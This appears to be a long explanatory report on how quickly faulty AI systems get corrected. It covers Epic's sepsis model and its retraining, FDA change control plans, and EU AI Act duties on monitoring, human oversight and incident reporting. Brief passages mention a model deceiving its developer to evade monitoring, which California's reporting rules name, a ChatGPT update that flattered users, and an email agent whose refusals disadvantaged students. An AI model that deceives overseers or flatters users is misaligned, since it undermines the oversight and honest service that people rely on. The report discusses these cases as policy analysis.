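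Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. But staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one (6,971 ÷ 183).

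Epic also objected that Michigan had set a low alert threshold, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. It couldn't have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies and gives an AUROC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. It also used a threshold of 6, which Epic recommended.

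### A model of doctors' suspicions

Much of the problem came from what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 and dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained this way learns to recognise the cases clinicians have already noticed. Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had started treatment.

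A later study of 77,000 adults tested this explanation by removing the predictions that the model had made after treatment began, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's AUROC then fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

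Hospitals could raise the threshold or switch the alerts off, and some did switch them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. These stopgaps spared doctors false alarms, but hospitals needed a different model to find more sepsis.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Epic released the first version |
| December 2018–October 2019 | Michigan treated the patients in the first large study |
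| June 2021 | Wong and colleagues published their results |
| November 2022 | Epic released version 2 |
| August 2023–November 2024 | Four large health systems, including Michigan, switched to version 2 |
| August 2025 | 95 organisations used version 2, and more than 100 still used the original |

Michigan switched to a new version of Epic's model about five years after the last patient in its first study. The study was published 20 months after that patient, Epic released the new version 17 months later, and Michigan started using it 24 months after that. The original was already missing sepsis cases in December 2018, when Michigan's study period began, so the correction lag was more than six and a half years for the organisations still running it in August 2025.

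### Training on a hospital's own patients

Epic's original model added up weighted risk factors, with the same weights at every hospital. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection. Epic said in a statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

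Epic now also recommends that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. This makes sense because the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, as University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports.

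Dutta and colleagues describe local training at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. It then ran the model from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. The hospital group could therefore change what the model had learned, but only within Epic's design.

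In the silent test, the AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases. The original model had flagged nearly as large a share of patients at Michigan but caught only a third of the cases. In both tests, only about one alert in nine was correct. The share was no higher in the silent test partly because sepsis was much rarer at Mass General Brigham, where it affected 2.9% of encounters.

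The model still relied on doctors' suspicions to some extent. Removing predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3. But removing predictions made after the first lactate test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, lowered it to 0.75.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two versions, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, about twice the original's share.

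The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so a hospital can't just copy another's setting. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model misses them all, it catches about 42 of every 100 cases there (0.6 × 70).

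These figures are also based on each patient's highest score, although staff respond to alerts one at a time. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2's AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each patient once but 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

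All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training and how much from Epic's new design.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital can't tell on the day of a sepsis alert whether the alert was right, whereas a tutor could judge a chat log as soon as she opened it. Doctors can often be certain of sepsis only after the fact, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a case counts only if the patient has a culture taken, receives at least two doses of antibiotics and shows organ damage within set periods. The hospital can confirm that a patient never developed sepsis only when the patient goes home, and 30-day survival takes a month to measure.

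A small hospital also has to wait for enough cases. Suppose it treats 20 patients with sepsis a month, and the model's sensitivity drops from 60% to 45%. The model would then catch about nine cases a month instead of 12. But a model with 60% sensitivity would catch nine or fewer in about 13% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Over four months, the expected total would be 36 of 80 cases instead of 48. A total of 36 or fewer would be good evidence of a decline, because it would happen less than 1% of the time if sensitivity were still 60%.

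The definition of sepsis adds uncertainty. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 2,366 did under the definition based on federal quality reporting. A hospital must use one definition consistently to measure a decline in a model's performance, and a model that performs well under that definition may not do so under another.

### Treatment that changes the result

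An alert is supposed to make doctors act, and what they do can change whether the patient later counts as having sepsis. This can make the model look better or worse than it is.

Suppose 1,000 patients are in hospital and 100 of them will develop sepsis if nobody acts early. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. If doctors never see the alerts, the model's sensitivity is 60% and 30% of its alerts are correct.

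Now suppose doctors see the alerts and prevent sepsis in 30 of the flagged patients by treating them early. The hospital then records only 70 cases, and the model flagged only 30 of these. Alternatively, suppose early treatment prevents nothing, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 40 patients whose organ damage has another cause. These patients now meet the definition of sepsis, and the model has flagged all of them.

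| | Doctors don't see the alerts | Early treatment prevents 30 cases | Alerts lead doctors to label 40 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| Flagged cases | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 71% |
| Alerts counted as correct | 30% | 15% | 50% |

The model gives the same 200 alerts every time, but it appears to perform worst when those alerts save 30 people from sepsis and best when they lead to unnecessary treatment.

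Retraining on these records can make the model worse. If early treatment prevents sepsis in 30 flagged patients, the new training data contain 30 people who had the warning signs but did not develop sepsis. The retrained model may give similar patients lower risk scores, and doctors may then treat them too late.

Hospitals can avoid the problem by testing a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did, but patients don't benefit from the alerts while they are hidden from doctors. A hospital could instead hide a random share of the alerts and compare the outcomes, though doctors may reasonably object to withholding a warning they believe is useful. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care.

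In Wong and colleagues' comparison, version 2 triggered the alerts while the original ran in the background. Any extra cultures and antibiotics that the alerts prompted would have favoured version 2. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small, although prevented cases and extra diagnoses could have cancelled each other out.

Death rates are harder to misread than diagnoses, but they also depend on who gets diagnosed. Dutta and colleagues mention a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. They caution that staff may simply have become more alert to sepsis and diagnosed milder cases. If a hospital has 100 sepsis patients and 20 die, the death rate is 20%. If staff also diagnose 50 mild cases and one of those patients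 dies, the rate falls to 14%, even though no one has been saved.

### Changes approved in advance

Epic apparently redesigned its model without needing a regulator's approval. Manufacturers have less freedom when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise their software as a medical device. The agency traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This is awkward for developers who expect to retrain their AI software repeatedly.

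The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception for changes that the provider defined in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

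FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends a plan with three parts. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays and expects hospitals to buy new types of scanner.

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer plans, which might include retraining the model on images from new scanners while keeping the same kind of input and medical use.

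The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides it into four topics, which in this example might cover the following:

- data management: where the new images come from, who labels them, and how the manufacturer keeps any patient's images from appearing in both the training and test sets;
- retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round of training;
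- performance evaluation: which tests the new version must pass, and what happens if it fails;
- update procedures: how the manufacturer releases the new version, tells hospitals about it and watches its performance.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a model trained on images from new scanners might get worse at reading images from old ones. The manufacturer could reduce that risk by keeping images from old scanners in the test set and blocking the release if performance on them declines.

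A typical test checks for "non-inferiority", meaning that the new version isn't worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is three percentage points and the test set contains 500 collapsed lungs. The old version finds 90% of them and the new one 91%. If the manufacturer treats the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.6 points worse to 4.6 points better, so the new version passes. With the same percentages but only 100 collapsed lungs, the interval would extend to seven points worse and the new version would fail. A manufacturer that wants to check women, children or one type of scanner separately therefore needs enough cases in each group.

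The developers of Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. The developers kept the test data sequestered from training and separated the datasets by patient. Before releasing the new version, they also had to check that it performed no worse than the old one in different groups of patients.

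### Few plans so far

Most manufacturers don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for their devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (17%) had a PCCP. A later study covering 2023 to 2025, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers did not use PCCPs and called this a "missed opportunity".

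The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Many of them predate the final guidance, and their manufacturers would need to file a new submission to add a plan. There seem to be no public figures on how often manufacturers with a plan have used it to update a device, so it is too early to say how much faster corrections have become.

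The potential gain is easier to estimate. If a new scanner makes the X-ray software miss two extra collapsed lungs a day, and a submission would take 150 days, a plan that avoids the submission prevents 300 misses. The plan doesn't speed up detection, diagnosis or retraining.

A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan isn't blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, serve a new medical purpose or use an entirely different model.

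Epic's correction would probably have fallen outside any plan written in 2018, because it changed both the type of model and the definition of sepsis. A plan to retrain the original model on newer records would have been easy to write, but the main fault would have remained, because the model would still have learned to predict when doctors intervened. It could also have passed every test that used the same definition of sepsis.

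This restriction is reasonable, since the FDA can't judge the risks of a change that nobody has described. But it means that plans speed up routine retraining much more than they speed up correcting a basic mistake.

### Who notices a decline

A retrained device can pass the manufacturer's tests and still do badly at a particular hospital. Version 2 of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.92 at one health system and 0.82 at another, even after local training. The hospital has the records needed to detect such a difference, but it may have nobody to analyse them. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that hospitals need data scientists to evaluate these models, according to Fierce Healthcare. Wong and colleagues noted in 2026 that health systems still commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients.

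Local retraining makes this harder, because each hospital then has a slightly different model and can't rely on another's results. Small hospitals may gain the most from outside help, because they have fewer staff and fewer cases to learn from. Mass General Brigham found no decline during its silent test, but the test lasted less than six months and needed a research team.

Hospitals could share some of this work. In the 2026 comparison, each health system analysed its own patients, and the researchers pooled the results without moving patient data between sites. Four small hospitals that each have 20 sepsis cases a month could together collect 80 cases in one month instead of four months. They would find a fault common to all four much sooner, although the pooled results could hide a decline at only one of them.

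## How the EU AI Act divides review and correction between provider and deployer

The hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model depended on Epic to correct it. In the EU, the AI Act gives legal duties to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. The provider must monitor the system after selling it and correct its faults. The deployer must supervise it in use, report problems and, in some cases, stop using it.

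As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators signed it on 8 July and fast-tracked it so that the postponement would take effect before 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the day it came into force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

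Systems already on the market when the new duties take effect generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A provider with an old, faulty model might therefore prefer a small patch to a redesign that would bring the model under the Act.

Suppose it is 2028, and 100 employers use a new recruitment tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. Recruiters can open any application, but they usually reject everyone who scores below 50. In March, the company that sells the tool releases an update that gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. Recruiters then start rejecting qualified applicants, more of them women than men. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the company has the duties of a provider and the employers have the duties of deployers.

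### Logs and the people who read them

Under Article 12, the tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the employers can spot risks and monitor how it is working. The provider (Article 19) and the employers (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

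If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control most of the logs. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. An employer that notices the problem in November may already have deleted the logs from March and April, which would have shown the scores changing.

*Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to choose the overseers and give them the necessary training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues explain that Article 14 lists what the provider should enable these people to do, including understand the tool's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The list doesn't mention understanding the tool's input, although a fault may start there, for example if the tool misreads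 the dates on a CV. Article 26 makes employers responsible for the quality of input data only to the extent that they control it.

The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the tool's interface and instructions, but the employer controls the recruiters' workload and working conditions. If a recruiter has to confirm a rejection every 12 seconds, a warning in the interface probably won't help much. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the employer's duty to train and support overseers as covering automation bias too, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

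Employers must tell applicants that they are using the tool. An applicant who suspects a mistake can complain, but she can't compare her score with other people's, so she is unlikely to know that the tool is penalising employment gaps.

### From a suspicion to a correction

The Act has duties for most stages of the correction lag, but few of them have a deadline in days.

| Stage | Employer | Provider | Time limit |
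|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitors the tool, following its instructions | Collects and analyses data on its performance | None |
| Diagnosis | Tells the provider and the authority about a risk | Investigates the causes | Employer: "without undue delay"; provider: "immediately" |
| Decision | Suspends use if the tool may present a risk | Decides whether to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool | Provider: "immediately" |
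| Making the fix | | Brings the tool back into line with the Act | "Immediately" |
| Rollout | | Informs distributors and, where applicable, employers | No number of days |

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, the provider must take corrective action and inform others once it has reason to think that the tool breaks the Act's rules. The employer must suspend use once it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk. An organisation that monitors less carefully will therefore usually face these duties later, although poor monitoring may itself break the law.

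Employers also have a practical reason not to look too hard for problems. If an employer receives 2,000 applications a month and a recruiter needs three minutes to read each, suspending the tool adds 100 hours of work a month. The employer might prefer a temporary fix, such as having recruiters read every application with an employment gap. That could remove most of the danger, but Article 26(5) doesn't mention partial measures.

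The duty to suspend is still stronger than anything the Austin school district could rely on when it asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, a request Waymo could decline. An employer with reason to believe that the tool threatens applicants' fundamental rights must stop using it, even if the provider disagrees.

The provider must first find out about the problem. If it has kept the February version, it can then quickly roll the tool back for all 100 employers before working on retraining, much as OpenAI did with the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

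### Where each side's view ends

Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example to show how hard it can be for an employer to recognise unfairness. A provider tells employers that its tool should select people from any minority group at 80% or more of the rate for the most-selected group. For one employer with ten male and ten female applicants, the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target. The employer's overseer may still judge the selection fair. To protect applicants' rights, she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

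The numbers are also too small. Seven places can't be divided equally between two groups, so one group gets at most three and the other at least four. With ten applicants in each group, the tool would miss the 80% target no matter how it chose the seven.

If all 100 employers had the same result, the tool would have selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. If it gave both groups the same chance of selection, a gap this large would appear less than once in 100,000 trials. The provider could see the pattern by combining the employers' results, but a single employer would have almost no evidence of it.

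But the provider may not have those results. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires it to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the tool's life, including data that "may be provided by deployers". Employers have to inform the provider "where relevant", but the Act does not generally require them to send it their hiring results every month. The provider can ask for the results in its contracts, subject to data protection law.

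The Commission could make this clearer. It originally had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. Since the Omnibus, it instead has to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves providers of recruitment tools three months to use it before their duties start. A template that listed the outcomes to collect from deployers, and how often, would do more to speed up detection than one that only covered providers' descriptions of their procedures.

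Neither the provider nor the employer automatically sees the most important outcome, which is how rejected applicants would have done in the job. The employer can only find out whether the people it hired do well. To find wrongly rejected applicants, recruiters have to read some rejected applications without relying on the score. If 4% of rejections are mistakes, a random sample of 50 has an 87% chance of including at least one. The provider can also use the sample to learn what the mistakes have in common, if the recruiters recognise them.

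Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The provider of a recruitment tool would probably depend on people even more, because rejecting a good candidate doesn't cause a crash that a monitor would detect.

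### Deadlines for serious incidents

A mistaken rejection may not be a "serious incident" under the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the tool rejected people at random because it couldn't open their files, employers would lose good candidates but might have nothing to report. A tool that disadvantages women without justification may breach non-discrimination law, in which case the reporting rules apply.

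An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the tool caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and always within a maximum number of days.

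The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and these rules already apply. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports for companies that have signed its safety chapter.

| Kind of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most powerful general-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
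|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If a recruitment tool discriminates in one country, its provider might have 15 days to report it, but only two days if the same tool is used across Europe.

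For high-risk systems, the deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some doubt about whose knowledge counts. If an employer discovers the discrimination on 1 June but doesn't tell the provider until 10 June, the 15 days could end on 16 June or 25 June. Either way, the 15 days don't start in March, when the tool began rejecting people.

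The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the reporting deadline is 15 days, 22 days can pass between someone noticing the incident and the authority acting. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Under the Code, signatories similarly send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

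A quick correction can destroy evidence, so Article 73 requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes. The provider doesn't need their permission. It can save a copy of the faulty version with its logs and settings, inform the authorities, and then change the system.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a draft that included the limit on altering a system. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has its own procedure, the *Serious incident guideline*, based on the Act's June 2024 text.

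Sidhu and colleagues raise the open question of whether harm from one model across many deployments, such as a fault that affects 100 employers, should count as one incident or many. They also note that the EU definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. If a recruiter notices discrimination before anyone is rejected, there may be no serious incident to report, although the employer would still have to warn the provider and the authority about the risk.

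California requires developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents even if no one has been harmed. For example, a developer has 15 days to report that a model deceived it to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it. New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident.

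These deadlines don't guarantee that the people affected will hear about an incident in time. A five-day limit would have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion. But under the Code, OpenAI would have reported to the EU's AI Office, not to the agency that had to repair the portal. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it may not cover some incidents involving unreleased models.

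### When retraining needs a new assessment

Before selling the recruitment tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

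A change that the provider planned in advance is therefore exempt, much as a US manufacturer can make the changes in an authorised change control plan. Article 43(4) repeats the exemption for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider decided on the changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

| Change to the recruitment tool | Likely result |
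|---|---|
| The provider returns to the February version, which has already passed assessment | No new assessment |
| The provider retrains the tool every three months, using data and tests described in the first assessment | No new assessment |
| The provider makes an unplanned change to how the tool treats employment gaps | New assessment if the change affects compliance |
| An employer moves the rejection threshold within the range in the instructions | No new assessment, and the employer remains a deployer |
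| An employer retrains the tool on its own past hires, which the provider hadn't planned | If this affects compliance, the employer becomes the provider |
| An employer adapts the tool to choose staff for dismissal | New purpose, so the employer probably becomes the provider |

In the third case, a good correction restores compliance, but the definition covers changes that "affect" compliance and doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. A cautious provider might therefore do a new assessment before releasing a correction that it is supposed to make immediately, though the provider could suspend or roll back the tool in the meantime.

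For recruitment tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A new assessment requires tests and documents, but the provider doesn't have to wait for a regulator, as a US device manufacturer may have to when a correction falls outside its plan. The provider can save more time by planning for corrections in the first assessment. It might commit to retraining whenever the difference between two groups exceeds a limit, and to releasing the new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests. The plan may not cover employment gaps, though, if the provider didn't think of them beforehand.

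Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then usually has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs.

Under the EU AI Act, the company legally responsible for a fault may not be able to correct it. For example, an employer that builds its own CV-screening tool on a general-purpose language model may become the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to correct any discrimination in the tool, although only the model's developer may be able to retrain the model.

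Planning for retraining can also let a deployer retrain a model without becoming the provider. Under the EU's rules, a hospital that trained a sepsis model on its own patients' data, as Mass General Brigham did, would probably remain a deployer if the supplier had included local training in its assessment.

### Tools that learn from their own rejections

If the recruitment tool learns from recruiters' decisions, its mistakes can become part of its training data. Recruiters mostly hire from the shortlist, so the tool receives few examples of good applicants it left off.

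Suppose half of all qualified applicants have an employment gap, but the tool shortlists them at two thirds the rate of the others. Applicants with gaps then make up 40% of the shortlist. Recruiters hire from that shortlist without favouring either group. The next version of the tool learns from those hires and underrates applicants with gaps by the same amount again, so their share of the shortlist falls to 31%. After one more round, it is 23%. The tool's recommendations appear to match recruiters' choices each time, because recruiters have been choosing from the people it recommended.

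Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate this kind of feedback loop or reduce its risk as far as possible, and must mitigate any loops that remain. One measure is to show recruiters some randomly chosen applicants without their scores and train the tool only on the decisions about those applicants. This yields less data, but the tool's earlier scores can't determine whom the recruiters see.

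The rule clearly covers a tool that updates itself. It is less clear whether the rule covers a fixed model that the provider retrains every few months on employers' decisions, although the loop works the same way. For example, OpenAI's goblin habit passed from one model to the next through reused outputs, though no model updated itself in use.

Monitoring is more important here because the exemption for planned changes means a learning tool can change a great deal without a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring after release is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. But a provider that compares each version only with recruiters' recent decisions will miss any bias those decisions already contain, so it also needs a sample of rejected applicants who have had a fresh review.

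### Does after-the-fact review count as human oversight?

An employer might want to let a hiring tool reject applicants automatically and have someone check the logs every Friday. Lawyers could disagree about whether this meets Article 14, and no court can have applied the article to a high-risk system yet, because the duty hasn't taken effect.

The dispute is partly about the words "during the period in which they are in use". If this means the months in which the employer uses the tool, the Friday review takes place during use. If it means the time when the tool is processing applications, someone who sees a rejection days later is too late. The deployer runtime described earlier is close to the second reading, and Baum and Laux place asynchronous review outside that runtime, but they don't claim to be interpreting the Act's terms.

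The article allows different arrangements. Oversight must be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 14*. Sterz and colleagues add that a provider doesn't have to implement every listed measure in every system. They count reversing a faulty decision or adjusting a system's parameters as oversight, and both can happen after an output. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its recommendations and report problems to the provider. But this tool only advises an admissions committee, so the overseer can still act before anyone is rejected.

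The strongest textual argument against relying on logs alone is that, under Article 14, overseers should be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the tool or to override its output. A reviewer who reads the logs on Friday can reverse a rejection only if the job is still open. The Act also has separate duties to monitor systems and keep logs. If periodic log review were enough for Article 14, those duties would already cover much of what human oversight is supposed to add.

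Baum and Laux don't say whether log review alone is enough. Their definition of a human overseer requires preparation and a real ability to reduce risks. The Friday reviewer might meet it if she could suspend the tool herself. Her case would be much weaker if she could only send comments to a provider that updates the tool twice a year.

How much she reduces risk also depends on how one measures it. Suppose the March update leads one employer to reject 20 qualified people a month, and nobody would otherwise notice for a year. If she finds the fault and suspends the tool after a month, she prevents 220 of 240 wrongful rejections, but this doesn't help the 20 people already rejected unless the employer reconsiders them. The more Article 14 is meant to protect each applicant's rights rather than reduce total harm, the harder it is to meet through later review.

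A recruiter can approve every rejection without thinking, so checking each one before it takes effect isn't necessarily better. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that oversight under Article 14 has to be effective, and that the article therefore requires measures that actually reduce automation bias. A single decision rarely proves that a recruiter was biased towards the tool's answer, but they suggest experts could look for signs in the records, such as decision timestamps. Later review may therefore be the only practical way to find out whether real-time oversight is working.

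After-the-fact review could also show when human overseers override the system too often. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may design tools that encourage people to override correct outputs, because the Act mentions overreliance but not excessive distrust. Those mistakes would harm employers and applicants.

AI agents make the timing more pressing. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision to allow each consequential action, block it or refer it to a person, and that a log nobody reads isn't enough. He develops software for this purpose, so he has an interest in the answer. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, objects that regulators don't review every keystroke in a bank, and that companies should first have to justify the permissions they give an agent. Sirkkavaara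 replies that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small share to people. His approach is more practical than having someone approve every action, but reviewers could still develop automation bias.

Employers rarely need to make recruitment decisions within seconds, so they can avoid much of the dispute by holding rejections for a few days while someone checks a sample for differences between groups. If the reviewer finds a problem, she can stop the whole batch before it is sent, which makes her review synchronous. A separate reviewer could examine several months of results for patterns that wouldn't show up in a single batch.

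Holding the letters might still not satisfy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. Article 22 generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux say this most naturally means that a person must take part in the decision. An applicant might have a claim under the GDPR if nobody read the rejection before it went out, even if the employer's oversight met Article 14 of the AI Act.

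## What review after the decision cannot do, and the replies

A reviewer who discovers on Friday that a hiring tool wrongly rejected an applicant on Tuesday can stop the tool from repeating the mistake, but the applicant has already received the rejection letter. Faster retraining wouldn't help that applicant. Baum and Laux note that anticipatory oversight can't change a particular decision either.

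### Decisions that have already taken effect

The organisation can still deal with the decision separately from the fault, by reopening the case or compensating the person. Appeals normally depend on people knowing that something went wrong, and rejected applicants rarely know this. But once the reviewer understands the fault, the employer can search the logs for everyone it affected and reconsider them without waiting for complaints. This works only for decisions that the employer can still reverse.

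Another option is to delay the effect of each decision so that reviewers have time to cancel it first. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong decisions a day, and reviewers notice and stop it after ten days. Without a delay, 1,000 wrong decisions take effect. If the organisation holds each decision for two days, reviewers can cancel the last 200, but 800 still take effect. To prevent them all, it would have to hold every decision for ten days, including the correct ones. Delay therefore works best when reviewers find faults quickly and the decisions can wait. It doesn't suit sepsis alerts, for example, because doctors can't wait two days for them.

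### Harms made of many small actions

Some harms build up across many decisions that each seem reasonable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an AI agent that manages correspondence for the leader of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, drafting replies and accepting or declining meetings. Whenever it declines a student's request for supervision, it has a decent reason, such as a slot already being taken. But students tend to ask at short notice and lose out to journalists and collaborators who booked earlier, so the refusals fall disproportionately on students, a pattern the group leader would never have agreed to.

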